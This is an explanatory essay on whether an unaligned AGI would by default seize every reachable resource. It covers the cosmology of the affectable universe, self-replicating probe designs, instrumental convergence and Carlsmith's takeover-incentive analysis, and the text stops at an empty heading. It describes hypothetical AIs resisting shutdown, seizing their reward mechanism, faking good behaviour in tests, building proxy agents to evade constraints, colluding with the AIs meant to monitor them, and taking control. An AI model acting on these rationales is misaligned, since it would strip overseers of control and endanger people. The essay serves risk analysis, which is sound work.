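# Would an unaligned AGI take over the lightcone by default, and can a safe AGI be one with a low rather than zero probability of catastrophe?

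## Where the question comes from, its terms, and the size of the lightcone

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. Some AI researchers hold that an AGI whose makers failed to give it the goals they intended would, unless something stopped it, take control of every resource it could reach, on Earth and then beyond. They often describe this as taking over the "lightcone", a physics term for everything in the future that something starting from Earth now could affect, given that nothing travels faster than light. Critics doubt that intelligence alone would lead to such behaviour. People also disagree about what it would mean to call an AGI safe, since no complicated machine is guaranteed never to fail.

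Most of this dispute appears in a short exchange from November 2021, in the comments under *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. The post is the transcript of a chat two months earlier between Yudkowsky and a group of mostly anonymous invitees. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is probably the best-known advocate of the pessimistic view. One commenter wrote that taking over the lightcone is the default behaviour of an AGI. The commenter added that anyone able to build an AGI that does not do this has already worked out how to impose some constraint on it. The constraint has to be quite broad, because the AGI must also refrain from creating other AGIs that would do the same damage.

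A second commenter asked whether "does not do this" meant a probability of about 0% or any probability below 100%. The task seemed trivial to this commenter on the weaker reading, and they suggested tossing a coin before the AGI produces any output and destroying it if the coin lands tails. A third replied that the coin toss did not address the original claim, and added that one harmless AGI does not stop other people from building a harmful one, a problem Yudkowsky had discussed at length in the chat.

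The exchange raises three questions. Would an unaligned AGI try to take everything by default? How improbable must a catastrophe be for an AGI to count as safe? And what does one developer's safe AGI achieve while others remain free to build unsafe ones? Answering one question doesn't settle the others. Someone might accept that an unaligned AGI would try to take over by default and still think that a well-constrained system with a one-in-a-million chance of takeover ought to run, or might think takeover unlikely for any particular system but worry about the total risk once fifty developers have built one.

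### The terms

A superintelligence is an AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The claim about the lightcone is mostly about such AIs. An AGI that only matched a competent person would find it much harder to overpower everyone else. But software can run in many copies at once, so the distinction between human-level AGI and superintelligence matters less than it would for humans.

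An AI is unaligned if its goals differ from those its developers intended by enough to matter when it acts freely. For example, a machine meant to cure diseases is unaligned if its only goal is to increase the number of patients its records list as cured, even though it has no malice. A takeover occurs when an AI gains control over the world's resources and future and people can no longer reverse this. A catastrophe is either the death of more than a billion people or a permanent loss of human control. Every takeover is thus a catastrophe, but an AI-designed plague that killed two billion people and left the survivors in charge would be a catastrophe without a takeover.

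"By default" means what happens if nobody does anything specific to prevent it, though writers differ a good deal on what counts as "nothing specific". MIRI's *The Problem*, for instance, calls human extinction the default outcome if governments do not step in to halt development of the technology. It says MIRI's research leadership puts the likelihood upward of 90% without an aggressive policy response in the near term. That forecast assumes companies continue whatever safety work they do now. The commenter's sentence about the lightcone concerned an AGI without any constraint at all, which is a different claim and in some ways easier to argue for.

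An agent's final goals are what it wants for their own sake, and its instrumental goals are what it wants because they help with something else. A student may want a degree in order to get a job, and the job in order to support a family. Perhaps only supporting the family is a final goal. The distinction matters here because agents with different final goals could share instrumental ones. For example, a machine whose final goal is to prove theorems and one whose final goal is to make steel both have a use for electricity.

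Much of the argument also treats an AGI as an agent that picks whichever action has the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and an action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose the steel-making machine values steel at one unit of utility per tonne. A reliable process yields 100 tonnes for certain, so its expected utility is 100. A risky process has a 60% chance of yielding 200 tonnes and a 40% chance of yielding nothing, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 0 = 120, and the machine chooses it. Now suppose the second hundred tonnes matter much less to the machine, so that 100 tonnes are still worth 100 units but 200 tonnes are worth only 120. The risky process then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 120 = 72, and the machine chooses the reliable one. Its choice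 changes only because utility now grows more slowly with the quantity of steel.

An agent of the first sort will accept long odds for a large enough prize. It therefore matters how large the prize is.

### How much of the universe is within reach

Space is expanding. If it weren't, a signal sent from Earth today would eventually reach every galaxy. Galaxies outside our immediate neighbourhood are receding from ours, and the more distant ones recede faster. The expansion is also speeding up, which cosmologists attribute to dark energy, an unidentified form of energy that fills space. In the standard cosmological model, ΛCDM, the density of dark energy never changes, and the distances between galaxy groups will eventually double about every 12 billion years.

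Accelerating expansion limits how far anything can travel. This is easiest to see if we measure all distances as they stand today, so that each galaxy keeps a fixed place on the map and the stretching of space appears as a slowing of whatever crosses it. Let a(t) be the factor by which space has stretched at time t, with a = 1 now. Light then covers map distance at a rate of c/a(t), where c is the speed of light, and its total reach is the integral of c/a(t) over all future time. Suppose the steady doubling began today. A light signal would cover about 8.7 billion light years on the map in the first 12 billion years, and half as much in each 12 billion years as in the 12 billion before. The total would never exceed about 17.3 billion light years, however long the signal travelled.

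The real figure is slightly smaller, because the expansion has not yet settled into that steady pattern. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts it at 16.5 billion light years and calls the sphere of that radius the affectable universe. The observable universe, from which light has had time to reach us, has a radius of 46.4 billion light years. Volume scales with the cube of the radius, so the affectable universe is about 4.5% of the size of the observable one, and more than 95% of the galaxies that astronomers could in principle observe now are already permanently out of reach. About 20 billion galaxies remain within reach, with roughly 10²¹ to 10²³ stars.

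The limit of what we can reach is what astronomers call the event horizon. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) places it at a redshift of about 1.8, in agreement with Ord, which means that light now arriving from galaxies at that distance has stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Space Telescope's deep-field pictures lie beyond it. People sometimes mistake the limit for the edge of the Hubble volume, which is closer, at about 14.4 billion light years, and beyond which galaxies recede faster than light. A signal from Earth can still catch up with some galaxies beyond that edge, because the space it travels through is also moving away from us, so its speed relative to Earth grows as it goes.

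The horizon's radius on the map also shrinks by about one light year per year. This puts an average of about three galaxies out of reach each year, which is only about one part in 5 billion of the total. Ord calculates that setting out a million years late would put about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies out of reach. A delay of 100 million years would lose 2%, one of a billion years 20%, and one of 10 billion years 80%. After roughly 150 billion years, only the Local Group will be left, the 55 galaxies, including ours, that gravity holds together against the expansion.

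Ord points out that a year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by even one part in 5 billion. He is writing about human civilisation, but the same arithmetic applies to any agent with ambitions on this scale. An AGI that wanted the whole lightcone would have almost no cosmological reason to hurry. If it did hurry, the reason would have to be something on Earth, such as the chance that people might switch it off or that a rival AGI might move first.

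Twenty billion galaxies is an upper bound, and a real craft would reach fewer. A craft that maintains a constant fraction of light speed can reach only that fraction of the distance, so at a tenth of light speed it can reach a thousandth of the volume. A craft that coasts would reach even less, because the expansion of space slows it down. Most of the matter is also not obviously usable, since 98% of it is dark matter or thin plasma between galaxies. Even so, the scale is far beyond anything on Earth. Humanity currently controls about 12 trillion watts of power. The Sun gives off about 30 trillion times as much, the Milky Way around 100 billion times as much as the Sun, and the affectable universe a billion times as much as the Milky Way.

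All of this assumes ΛCDM, and there is more evidence against that model now than when Ord wrote. *DESI DR2 Results II* (2025) combined a very large survey of galaxy positions with measurements of the microwave radiation left over from the early universe, and found evidence at 3.1 standard deviations that dark energy changes over time. Chance alone would produce a discrepancy that large about once in 500 tries. Other combinations of data gave stronger or weaker evidence, none above 4.2 standard deviations. In June 2026, *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (Lea, 2026) reported that the acceleration itself had survived a recent challenge. By November, *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) was describing new hints that dark energy is weakening and a remote possibility that the universe will one day collapse.

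The number of reachable galaxies depends on how dark energy behaves in the long run, which cosmologists describe with a number w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. ΛCDM sets w at exactly −1. For a constant value between −1 and −1/3, the expansion still accelerates and only finitely many galaxies are ever reachable, much as in ΛCDM. Above −1/3 there is no such limit, and a traveller could in principle keep reaching new galaxies forever, though most of the matter there might have decayed before it arrived. Below −1, the expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and atoms, so an ambitious agent would have limited time. The figure of 20 billion reachable galaxies could therefore be badly wrong in either direction. For an AGI in the coming centuries, the value of w makes no practical difference to the resources of our own solar system and galaxy.

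### From one planet to every reachable galaxy

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, tried to design a practical way to reach galaxies that are reachable in principle. They were interested in the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any sign of aliens if intelligent life is at all common. They reasoned that if humans could plausibly send probes to other galaxies, older civilisations could have done so too, which makes the lack of any sign of them harder to explain. Their work depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that anything that occurs in nature can eventually happen under human control, which covers both self-replicating machines and artificial intelligence. The second is that any task a person can perform can be automated.

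The project begins on Mercury with one square kilometre of solar panels. They power equipment that mines the planet, launches the material into orbit and turns it into more solar collectors, which beam energy back to the mine. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the collectors deliver a third of the energy that falls on them, that a tenth of this goes into lifting material off the planet, that each batch takes five years to process and place in orbit, and that half of Mercury is suitable material. Under these assumptions growth is exponential, and Mercury is gone after 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four. A swarm of thin mirrors then surrounds the Sun and captures most of its light. Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun emits in about 80 minutes.

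The payload is a machine that can build copies of itself and much else from the material it finds on arrival. The paper sets its mass at 30 grams, based on a comparison with an acorn, which weighs about a gram and contains everything needed to grow a large, solar-powered oak that makes more acorns. The remaining mass is for an AI, its blueprints and some manipulator arms. The paper's cautious alternative is 500 tonnes, from a detailed 1980 design by the engineer Robert Freitas that used little beyond the technology foreseeable at the time.

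The probe must carry fuel to slow its payload down on arrival, so its total mass depends heavily on the type of rocket and the speed. It needs no fuel for launch, because long magnetic guns that stay at home fire it using energy from the swarm, with an assumed efficiency of 50%. Dust is the main hazard on the way. At 99% of light speed, a grain of about a billionth of a gram hits with the force of a grenade, and Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about 31 probes must leave for every one that arrives at the most distant targets. They round this up to 40, and send two per galaxy at the lower speeds.

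They then work out how long the swarm would have to run to launch probes at every galaxy within range:

| Means of slowing down | Mass of probe (30 g payload) | Speed at launch | Galaxies in range | Launch time, 30 g payload | Launch time, 500 t payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 50% of light speed | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
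| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| Expansion of space only | 1 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The six hours in the title are the worst case for the small payload. The count of 4.1 billion galaxies is lower than Ord's 20 billion partly because Armstrong and Sandberg include only bright galaxies and partly because their probes coast and lose speed. On arrival, each payload would build its own swarm around a star and send slower probes to the other stars in its galaxy, so two or three generations of copying would reach nearly all of them.

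"Eternity in Six Hours" identifies the dust and the efficiency of the rockets as the weakest parts of its analysis. The number of spare probes needed grows exponentially with the density of dangerous grains, and ten times as much dust would raise the number of probes per galaxy from 31 to about 700 trillion. Armstrong and Sandberg accept that it would be hard to get beyond the Local Group in such a universe. Their dust calculation also assumes that each coasting probe has a cross-section of one square centimetre. A five-kilogram probe with the density of iron would then be a rod about six metres long, which is conceivable. A 15-tonne fusion probe with the same density and cross-section would be 19 kilometres long, so the six-hour figure in particular looks optimistic.

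Other assumptions in the design are conservative, however. It doesn't use shields, or magnetic sails that could brake against the target galaxy's magnetic field. Aiming for clusters of galaxies and spreading out from there could cut the energy needed by a further factor of a hundred or a thousand. An agent that could wait would lose almost nothing if the launch took ten thousand years rather than six hours. The first stage, the swarm around the Sun, requires no travel between galaxies and would by itself supply trillions of times more power than people use today.

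So under known physics, the limit on useful resources is far above what a single planet holds, and an agent with a use for more would go on finding more for a very long time. Calculations about probes can't show whether an AGI would have such a use. Armstrong and Sandberg do suggest one motive for aliens that also applies to machines. A civilisation with no desire for other galaxies might still occupy them, because a rival could otherwise take them and turn their resources against it, and because getting there first takes so few resources.

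### Losing Earth would be enough

The outcome for people does not depend on this astronomy. A machine that took control of the Earth and never launched a probe would already fully meet the definition of a catastrophe. It could also do great harm without being hostile. *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, sets out the case that an AI wholly indifferent to living things would destroy them all, because it could use their atoms for something else and the biosphere stores a good deal of energy. On that account, people would die at the very start of the expansion.

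The same point came up later in the 2021 thread, in an objection that an AGI could fail its makers critically without taking over the lightcone. According to the objection, if alignment required only leaving the lightcone alone, an AGI that blew up the Earth could count as aligned.

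## The argument that an unaligned AGI would take every resource it can reach

### Three meanings of "by default"

The claim that an unaligned AGI would take over the lightcone by default has at least three readings, and people who seem to disagree about it sometimes mean different things by it. On one reading, an AGI takes over by default if most possible final goals would make takeover worth attempting. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes this idea precise by imagining an agent whose utilities are drawn at random. The draw favours no outcome in advance and gives every pattern of preferences some chance, so it represents near-total ignorance about what the agent wants. A default tendency is then something that such an agent would more likely than not do.

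Another reading concerns what today's training methods would produce. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe several ways those methods could produce an AI with dangerous goals. Developers might specify a goal loosely, and the AI might pursue it in a way nobody intended. An AI might also learn a different goal that leads to the intended behaviour throughout training and testing, but to different behaviour once it is in use. Or it might seize control of the mechanism that issues its rewards, which would give it a reason to keep people away from that mechanism. Bengio and colleagues treat the likelihood of a catastrophe as unknown and argue for caution largely because of how severe it would be.

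People also use "by default" in the earlier sense of what would happen if nobody took precautions. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro describes tendencies that will be "present unless explicitly counteracted". AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, assumes only that nobody makes *further* special effort to reduce the risk in its *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* (2024). The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a more extreme case, a developer with no concern at all about AIs going rogue.

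The claim can easily be true in one of these senses and false in another. Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, borrows an example from the researcher Ben Garfinkel: most arrangements of car parts don't form a working car, but this is no reason to expect a particular car not to work, because somebody arranged its parts with care. Similarly, most possible goals might favour takeover while the goals that training produces do not. Conversely, even if most possible goals gave an agent no use for power, developers who trained their systems to run businesses for years at a time might still give them goals that did. And a company that skipped every safeguard might produce a power-seeking AI even if no existing company would, because existing companies train against such behaviour.

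An argument about possible goals therefore needs a further premise to apply to real AIs. Tarsney states, but does not defend, the premise that if most goals favour seeking power, developers will find it hard to be very confident before they deploy an AI that they have trained the tendency out of it. He also notes that he has given no argument that the goals of actual AIs will be anything like random.

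### From a chess robot to paperclips

In a March 2008 conference talk on his paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro argued that even a chess robot could be dangerous. He said that a robot whose only goal was to win as many games as possible would behave like a human sociopath obsessed with chess. It would have a reason to resist being turned off, because it would win no more games once it was off. It would also have a reason to break into other machines and copy itself onto them, because more computers would help it play. It would have these reasons even though its goal includes nothing about survival or property.

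The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) split this reasoning into two theses in *The Superintelligent Will*. One, the orthogonality thesis, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A superintelligence's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to maximise the number of paperclips in its future lightcone. One objection is that so intelligent a being would realise such a goal was pointless. Bostrom answers with David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. But the thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if a fully rational being would have to care about moral facts, a machine might plan superbly without being fully rational.

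The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five: surviving, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and acquiring resources. He objects to Omohundro's word "drives" for these goals because it suggests an inner urge, which people don't need in order to find something useful, such as filing a tax return.

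Together, the theses suggest that people could not count on a superintelligence to share their values, or on a harmless-sounding goal to make it safe. Bostrom thought that a very wide range of goals would lead a superintelligence without serious rivals to send out self-replicating probes and keep spreading until the expansion of the universe put everything else out of reach. He added two qualifications that later versions of the argument often leave out. The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not how easy it would be to give a superintelligence any particular goal. And if other agents of similar power exist, or might exist, the strategy becomes complicated in ways that he said nobody yet fully understood.

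### The argument in five premises

The reasoning that leads from an unaligned AGI to the loss of the lightcone has roughly this form:

1. A capable AGI will pursue long-range goals.
2. Those goals will not be the ones its developers intended.
3. For most goals, more resources always help.
4. The AGI will be able to take those resources even if people oppose it.
5. It will also build successors that do the same, unless something constrains it.

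If all five are true, the AGI and its successors end up with everything they can reach. The first four are enough for a takeover of the Earth.

MIRI's *The Problem* contains the strongest current version of this argument, and MIRI's estimate of a more than 90% risk of extinction depends on something close to the first four premises. *The Problem* uses the chess program Stockfish as a model. Stockfish has no feelings about its opponent, but it captures pieces and limits the opponent's options because this helps it win. If something blocks its plan, it finds another. MIRI expects a superintelligence to treat the physical world in the same way, with people as obstacles if they might switch it off, change its goals or build a rival. Its developers would have wanted this persistence, because the machine could not finish long and difficult tasks without it.

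For four equally likely premises to support 90%, each would need a probability of about 97.4% given the ones before it, since 0.974⁴ ≈ 0.90. MIRI reaches its figure differently. It argues that many separate paths lead to the same outcome, so blocking one would not help much, and it compares humanity's prospects to a lottery in which most tickets lose. This is a fair answer if the paths are separate, but an AI with no long-range goals, or with the intended ones, would block many of them at once.

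The argument for premise 3 starts from the fact that matter and energy are useful for almost anything. Bostrom adds that an agent with sufficiently advanced technology could turn them into whatever it valued, or into faster thinking, backup copies and defences. Self-replicating probes would let it gather more resources with very little effort, so even a slight benefit might make that worthwhile. But the philosopher David Thorstad has criticised the theorems that are supposed to support the premise, and an AGI's goals might be easy to satisfy or last only a short time.

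### Would a capable AGI have long-range goals?

Omohundro thought that sufficiently advanced AIs would maximise expected utility, because anything else would leave them open to exploitation. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, and a trader could charge them for each leg. Economists call this a money pump. Omohundro argued that an AI able to examine and rewrite itself would notice such flaws and remove them, even if nobody was exploiting them yet.

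The mathematics behind this is a representation theorem, which shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms will act as if it maximises expected utility. Completeness means the agent can compare any two options. Transitivity rules out circles like the one above. Independence means that if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that might yield A to an otherwise identical gamble that might yield B. Continuity means that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C as long as the chance of C is small enough.

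*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) finds problems at each step from these axioms to a prediction about AGI. Nobody has constructed a money pump against agents that violate continuity. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a risk of C, whether that risk is 10%, 0.01% or one in a trillion. This is strange, but it does not guarantee that the agent will lose anything.

Bales also doubts that a capable AGI would avoid exploitation altogether, since successful institutions don't. Many company boards decide by majority vote. On a board of three, Alice and Bob might prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol Y to Z, and Carol and Alice Z to X. The board's preferences are then circular, although each member's are consistent. Firms survive anyway, presumably because few people can exploit this and because swindlers have easier methods, such as lying. Removing every inconsistency would also take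 a lot of effort, which might be better spent on learning about the stock market. With a detailed enough picture of the world, no feasible computer could maximise expected utility exactly.

Even a perfect maximiser might be impossible to predict, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that never moves, for example, maximises a utility function that is highest when it stays still. So even if we know that an AGI will maximise expected utility, we can't predict anything about what it will do until we know something about what it values.

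Other work has weakened the argument further. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to a decision rule that protects agents from money pumps even when they cannot compare some options. *Absolutist AI* (2023) discusses systems trained with absolute constraints, such as a prohibition that no amount of benefit can outweigh. Arguments from exploitation assume that training rewards an AI only for the value of the outcomes it produces, which is not true of these systems.

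All this damages Omohundro's derivation, but premise 1 doesn't depend on it. People regularly violate the axioms and still build dams, win wars and drive other species to extinction. AI Impacts' definition of goal-directed behaviour includes them, since it requires only that a system systematically make some states of the world more likely than others. MIRI argues, also without relying on the axioms, that a machine can complete a project lasting months in a world that keeps disrupting plans only if it notices obstacles, works around them and doesn't give up. MIRI regards solving problems over long periods as essentially the same as pursuing goals. Bales himself allows that the pressure to be competent will probably push AGIs somewhat closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations they meet often. He suggests that finding out what goals they will have may matter more.

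The more serious doubt is about what kind of goal-pursuing AI would be useful enough to build. AI Impacts points out that horses pursue goals mildly, and are probably worth much more to people than horses that zealously optimised for something would be. Many tasks might not need agents. Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate probabilities without trying to bring anything about, and could also check the actions that other AIs propose. The usual reply is that companies want systems that can run a laboratory or a business with little supervision, and that those systems must plan.

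But they need not plan very far ahead. In a follow-up essay of February 2025, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith sees no strong commercial reason to build AIs that care about an unlimited future. Many tasks take hours or days, and longer ones might involve helping a company grow over five years or managing someone's retirement savings. An AI might still come to care about an unlimited future by accident, for example if it was trained to avoid harm and took this to include harm in the distant future. But the classic argument often depends on an AI that cares about the entire history of the lightcone, and as Carlsmith wrote in 2024, the demand for capable assistants doesn't support that assumption. A five-year goal could perhaps motivate an AI to take over the Earth if it could do so quickly, but it would give the AI no reason to send probes on journeys of billions of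 years.

So premise 1 is plausible for goals that extend years ahead, at least for the AGIs that companies most want to build, but much less plausible for goals that extend to the end of time.

### Would it have the wrong goals?

Premise 2 is in one sense true by definition, because the claim is about an *unaligned* AGI. It becomes an assumption that could be false when someone uses the argument to forecast what will happen, as MIRI does. How wrong the goals are also matters, because an AGI whose goal was human welfare but which gave privacy slightly too little weight would be very different from one whose goal was to make paperclips.

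MIRI's case begins with the fact that nobody writes a modern AI's goals into it. A learning algorithm adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves as its trainers wish, and the trainers cannot tell from the numbers why it does so. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a goal that would be safe for a very capable AI to pursue, and inner alignment is the problem of getting any chosen goal into the AI. MIRI thinks inner alignment is the more basic problem, and illustrates it with evolution. Natural selection "trained" humans only to pass on their genes, but it gave them a taste for sugar and fat, which was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food.

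One objection is that this worry applies to an earlier kind of AI, because large language models can already infer what people mean. If someone asks for help curing a disease, a model can infer without being told that killing the patients doesn't count. Tarsney notes that the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini argue on related grounds that agents built from language models, which take their objectives from ordinary sentences, are easier to align than agents that learn a goal purely from rewards.

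Proponents reply that an AI can understand a goal without having it, just as a competent fraudster understands honesty without being honest. The orthogonality thesis is the more general claim that an agent can know what people value without wanting to promote it. MIRI points out that an AI could pass an ethics test by giving the answers its developers want, without sharing the values behind them. Training an AI to behave safely need not make it care about people either.

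This reply is correct, but it isn't enough to establish premise 2. It shows only that an AI that understands people *might* not care about them. Whether training will produce such an AI is a separate question, and the AI's understanding could affect the answer. A system can't learn to value human welfare without a concept of it. If the system already has one, training can use that concept, and developers don't need to define welfare in a formula first. The AI's understanding therefore makes it much easier to specify what we want, but making the AI want it is still difficult.

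MIRI also argues, about that second difficulty, that no amount of behavioural testing could show that a superintelligence was friendly. Training and testing act on behaviour, and an AI that shares its developers' goals would behave identically to one waiting for an opportunity for as long as good behaviour suited them both. A laboratory test cannot offer a real chance to take over the world. It seems right that behaviour alone can't settle the matter, but it doesn't follow that training is more likely to produce the waiting AI. Carlsmith calls it an open empirical question whether developers can exert enough selection on an AI's motives, and AI Impacts observes that people's values already differ a good deal without this being fatal. An imperfectly trained AI's values might fall within that range.

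Another objection is to the orthogonality thesis itself. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest that an AGI might deliberately change its own utility function to bargain better, for instance so that others could trust its promises or believe its threats. Its goals would then depend partly on its intelligence and on the agents around it, and AGIs in fierce competition might end up with nearly the same goals. Bostrom had already allowed that an agent might adopt promise-keeping as a final goal, and let others verify it, if nobody would otherwise make deals with it. This would do little to protect people unless the AGI needed their trust, because if it dealt mainly with other AGIs, its goals would adapt to them.

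### Could it win, and would it try?

According to MIRI, a superintelligence would be at least as capable as a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and think ten thousand times as fast as humans. It would do about two hundred years of thinking each week. Experiments would slow it down, since cells and chemicals would still react at their usual speed. MIRI answers that it would therefore plan as carefully as the designers of space probes do, and would favour very small machines or engineered microbes, which are quicker to test. It could also prepare several takeover attempts at once, and only one would have to succeed.

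AI Impacts doubts that the contest would be so unequal. The AGI's opponents would be people equipped with the best available technology, including other AIs. Some tasks leave little room for improvement, and nobody knows how many strategically important tasks are like this. Intelligence helps in acquiring power, but so do money, allies, legal authority and existing armies, which a new AI would mostly lack. The argument for takeover also seems to apply to large corporations. They pursue goals that nobody would choose for humanity and can do far more than any one person, yet they have not taken over the world. However, corporations think at human speed and depend on staff who can refuse orders or inform on them.

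If many AIs of comparable ability exist, they and human institutions might hold each other in check. One commenter under Carlsmith's 2024 essay argued that in that case violent takeover would usually be a bad choice even for an AI that didn't care about people, because wars are wasteful and everyone whose plans a takeover would ruin, including other unaligned AIs, has a reason to resist. An AI that wanted paperclips could instead sell its labour and buy an enormous number of them. On this view, future wars are likely to have humans and AIs on both sides.

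An AI might trade with people or avoid war, which weakens this argument without refuting it. Trade protects the weaker party only while trading with it is worth more than removing it or using it as raw material. MIRI gives the example of horses, many of which people turned into glue once they had cars. An AI could also end up in control without a war, by persuading people or lobbying for laws that gradually left them with no say. Even an AI that bought everything lawfully would have taken over if people could no longer reverse it.

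Whether an AI would attempt a takeover depends on more than whether it could succeed. Carlsmith sorts the conditions under which an attempt would be rational into three groups. The first concerns agency. The AI must be able to make plans, act on them, and stick to a plan long enough to carry it out, and takeover must be among the options it considers. The second concerns motivation. The AI must care about some outcome in the world, over a period long enough both to take power and to use it. An AI that only wants coffee in five minutes has no use for a takeover that takes a month. The third concerns incentives. The best available takeover plan must be better, by the AI's own standards, than the best plan without a takeover.

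Whether an AI has an incentive to attempt a takeover depends heavily on its odds of success. Let S be the AI's utility if a takeover succeeds, F its utility if the attempt fails, B the utility of its best peaceful option, and p the probability of success. An attempt is rational if pS + (1 − p)F > B, or equivalently if p exceeds (B − F)/(S − F). Suppose that success is worth 100, failure 0 and peaceful cooperation 90. The AI should then try only if it has more than a 90% chance of succeeding. If it also dislikes deceiving people so strongly that the deception involved would lower the value of success to 80, it should not try at any odds, because peaceful cooperation is still worth 90.

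If the AI is so powerful that p is practically 1 and dozens of different routes are open to it, how bad failure would be no longer matters. Its dislike of deception hardly matters either, because it can probably find a route that requires none, or that involves only things it doesn't count as deception. S then only has to be slightly larger than B for the AI to prefer takeover, and for almost any goal that reaches into the future, total control is probably worth at least slightly more than partial control. Carlsmith's main point is that the classic argument depends heavily on this special case, in which takeover would be very easy, likely to succeed and possible in a wide variety of ways. He thinks such a situation would be extremely frightening. If the AI is less powerful, the outcome depends on details of its motives that the classic argument rarely covers.

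Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion using decision theory. Nearly absolute power would tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless their prospects without it were already very good or they would lose a great deal by trying to get it. In a world with many powers, like the present one, where seeking power is dangerous and rules out other things an agent might want, knowing that power is useful may help little in predicting what an AI will do.

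How easy takeover would be depends partly on what else exists when the first superintelligence arrives. Carlsmith pointed out in 2025 that slightly weaker AIs will already have been at work by then, some of them improving security at the company that builds the superintelligence, and that competitors may be close behind. It isn't clear how much of an advantage a superintelligence would have over large numbers of fast, slightly less capable AIs. Carlsmith still finds it disturbingly plausible that the first one could take over alone if progress were very rapid.

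If people can restrain one powerful AI only with the help of other AIs, their safety depends on those AIs' motives. The other AIs might join forces with the one they are supposed to watch, or each might separately stop obeying people. They would also tend to fail together, because copies of a single model have nearly the same motives, and models from different companies may share faults if the companies train them in similar ways. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about preventing any one AI from becoming dominant, but much less hopeful about avoiding a situation in which AIs collectively could disempower humanity if enough of them chose to.

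Premise 4 is therefore more secure for AIs as a group than for any single AGI. This matters for the claim about the lightcone because several AIs with different goals might divide it or fight over it, without any one of them getting all of it.

### Would it build successors like itself?

An AGI could reach almost everything in the lightcone only through successors. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes each carry an AI, so an AGI that never made another AI would not get very far. On Earth, successors also offer a way around constraints. Omohundro argued that if developers blocked an AI from altering its own code, and better code would serve its goals, it would treat the block as a problem to solve and might build proxy agents to do what it could not do itself. He expected the same result if its makers gave it a revulsion against self-modification. Carlsmith mentions an AI that has a constraint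 against killing but none against designing another system that will kill. The broad constraint that the 2021 commenter had in mind would have to cover such cases.

A good objection to premise 5 comes partly from Omohundro's own reasoning. An agent that wants its goals fulfilled has to worry that a successor will have different ones. A slight error in building the successor could produce a powerful rival, so an AGI faces an alignment problem much like the one its makers faced. In Bales's example, an AGI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor with consistent preferences must lack at least one of these, and might prefer A to C. It would then spend resources on replacing C with A, which the original AGI considers worse. An inconsistent AGI may therefore have a reason not to build a consistent successor, which also casts doubt on the idea that AIs would improve themselves step by step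 into perfect maximisers.

An easier option for software is to copy itself exactly. A copy needs no new alignment work if the original's goals are about the world, such as the number of paperclips in it. If the original's goal is power for itself, each copy's goal will be power for that copy, and they may become rivals. Carlsmith compares this to cloning a psychopathic egoist.

Exact copies of an AGI could fill a great deal of space, but they would be no more capable than the original. To build a more intelligent successor that shared its goals, the AGI would have to solve the alignment problem, which human researchers have not solved. A superintelligence might manage this, but an AGI of roughly human ability might not. If it understood this, it would have the same reason as people to be wary of creating a mind it could not control.

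## What has been proved about power-seeking

Premise 3 of the argument is that for most goals, more resources always help. Several people have tried to turn this into a theorem, and a small example illustrates the basic idea. An agent must choose between a red door with one prize behind it and a blue door with two, of which it can keep one. We don't know what the agent likes, so we draw its value for each prize independently from the same distribution. Each prize is then equally likely to be its favourite, and since two of the three are behind the blue door, the agent picks that door two times in three.

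The agent wants a particular prize, and that prize is more often behind the blue door, so the agent doesn't have to want options for their own sake. The result assumes that both doors are equally easy to open, that the agent cares only about the prize, and that nobody has chosen its tastes. Much of the dispute over the theorems is about whether anything like these assumptions holds for a real AI.

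### Counting outcomes

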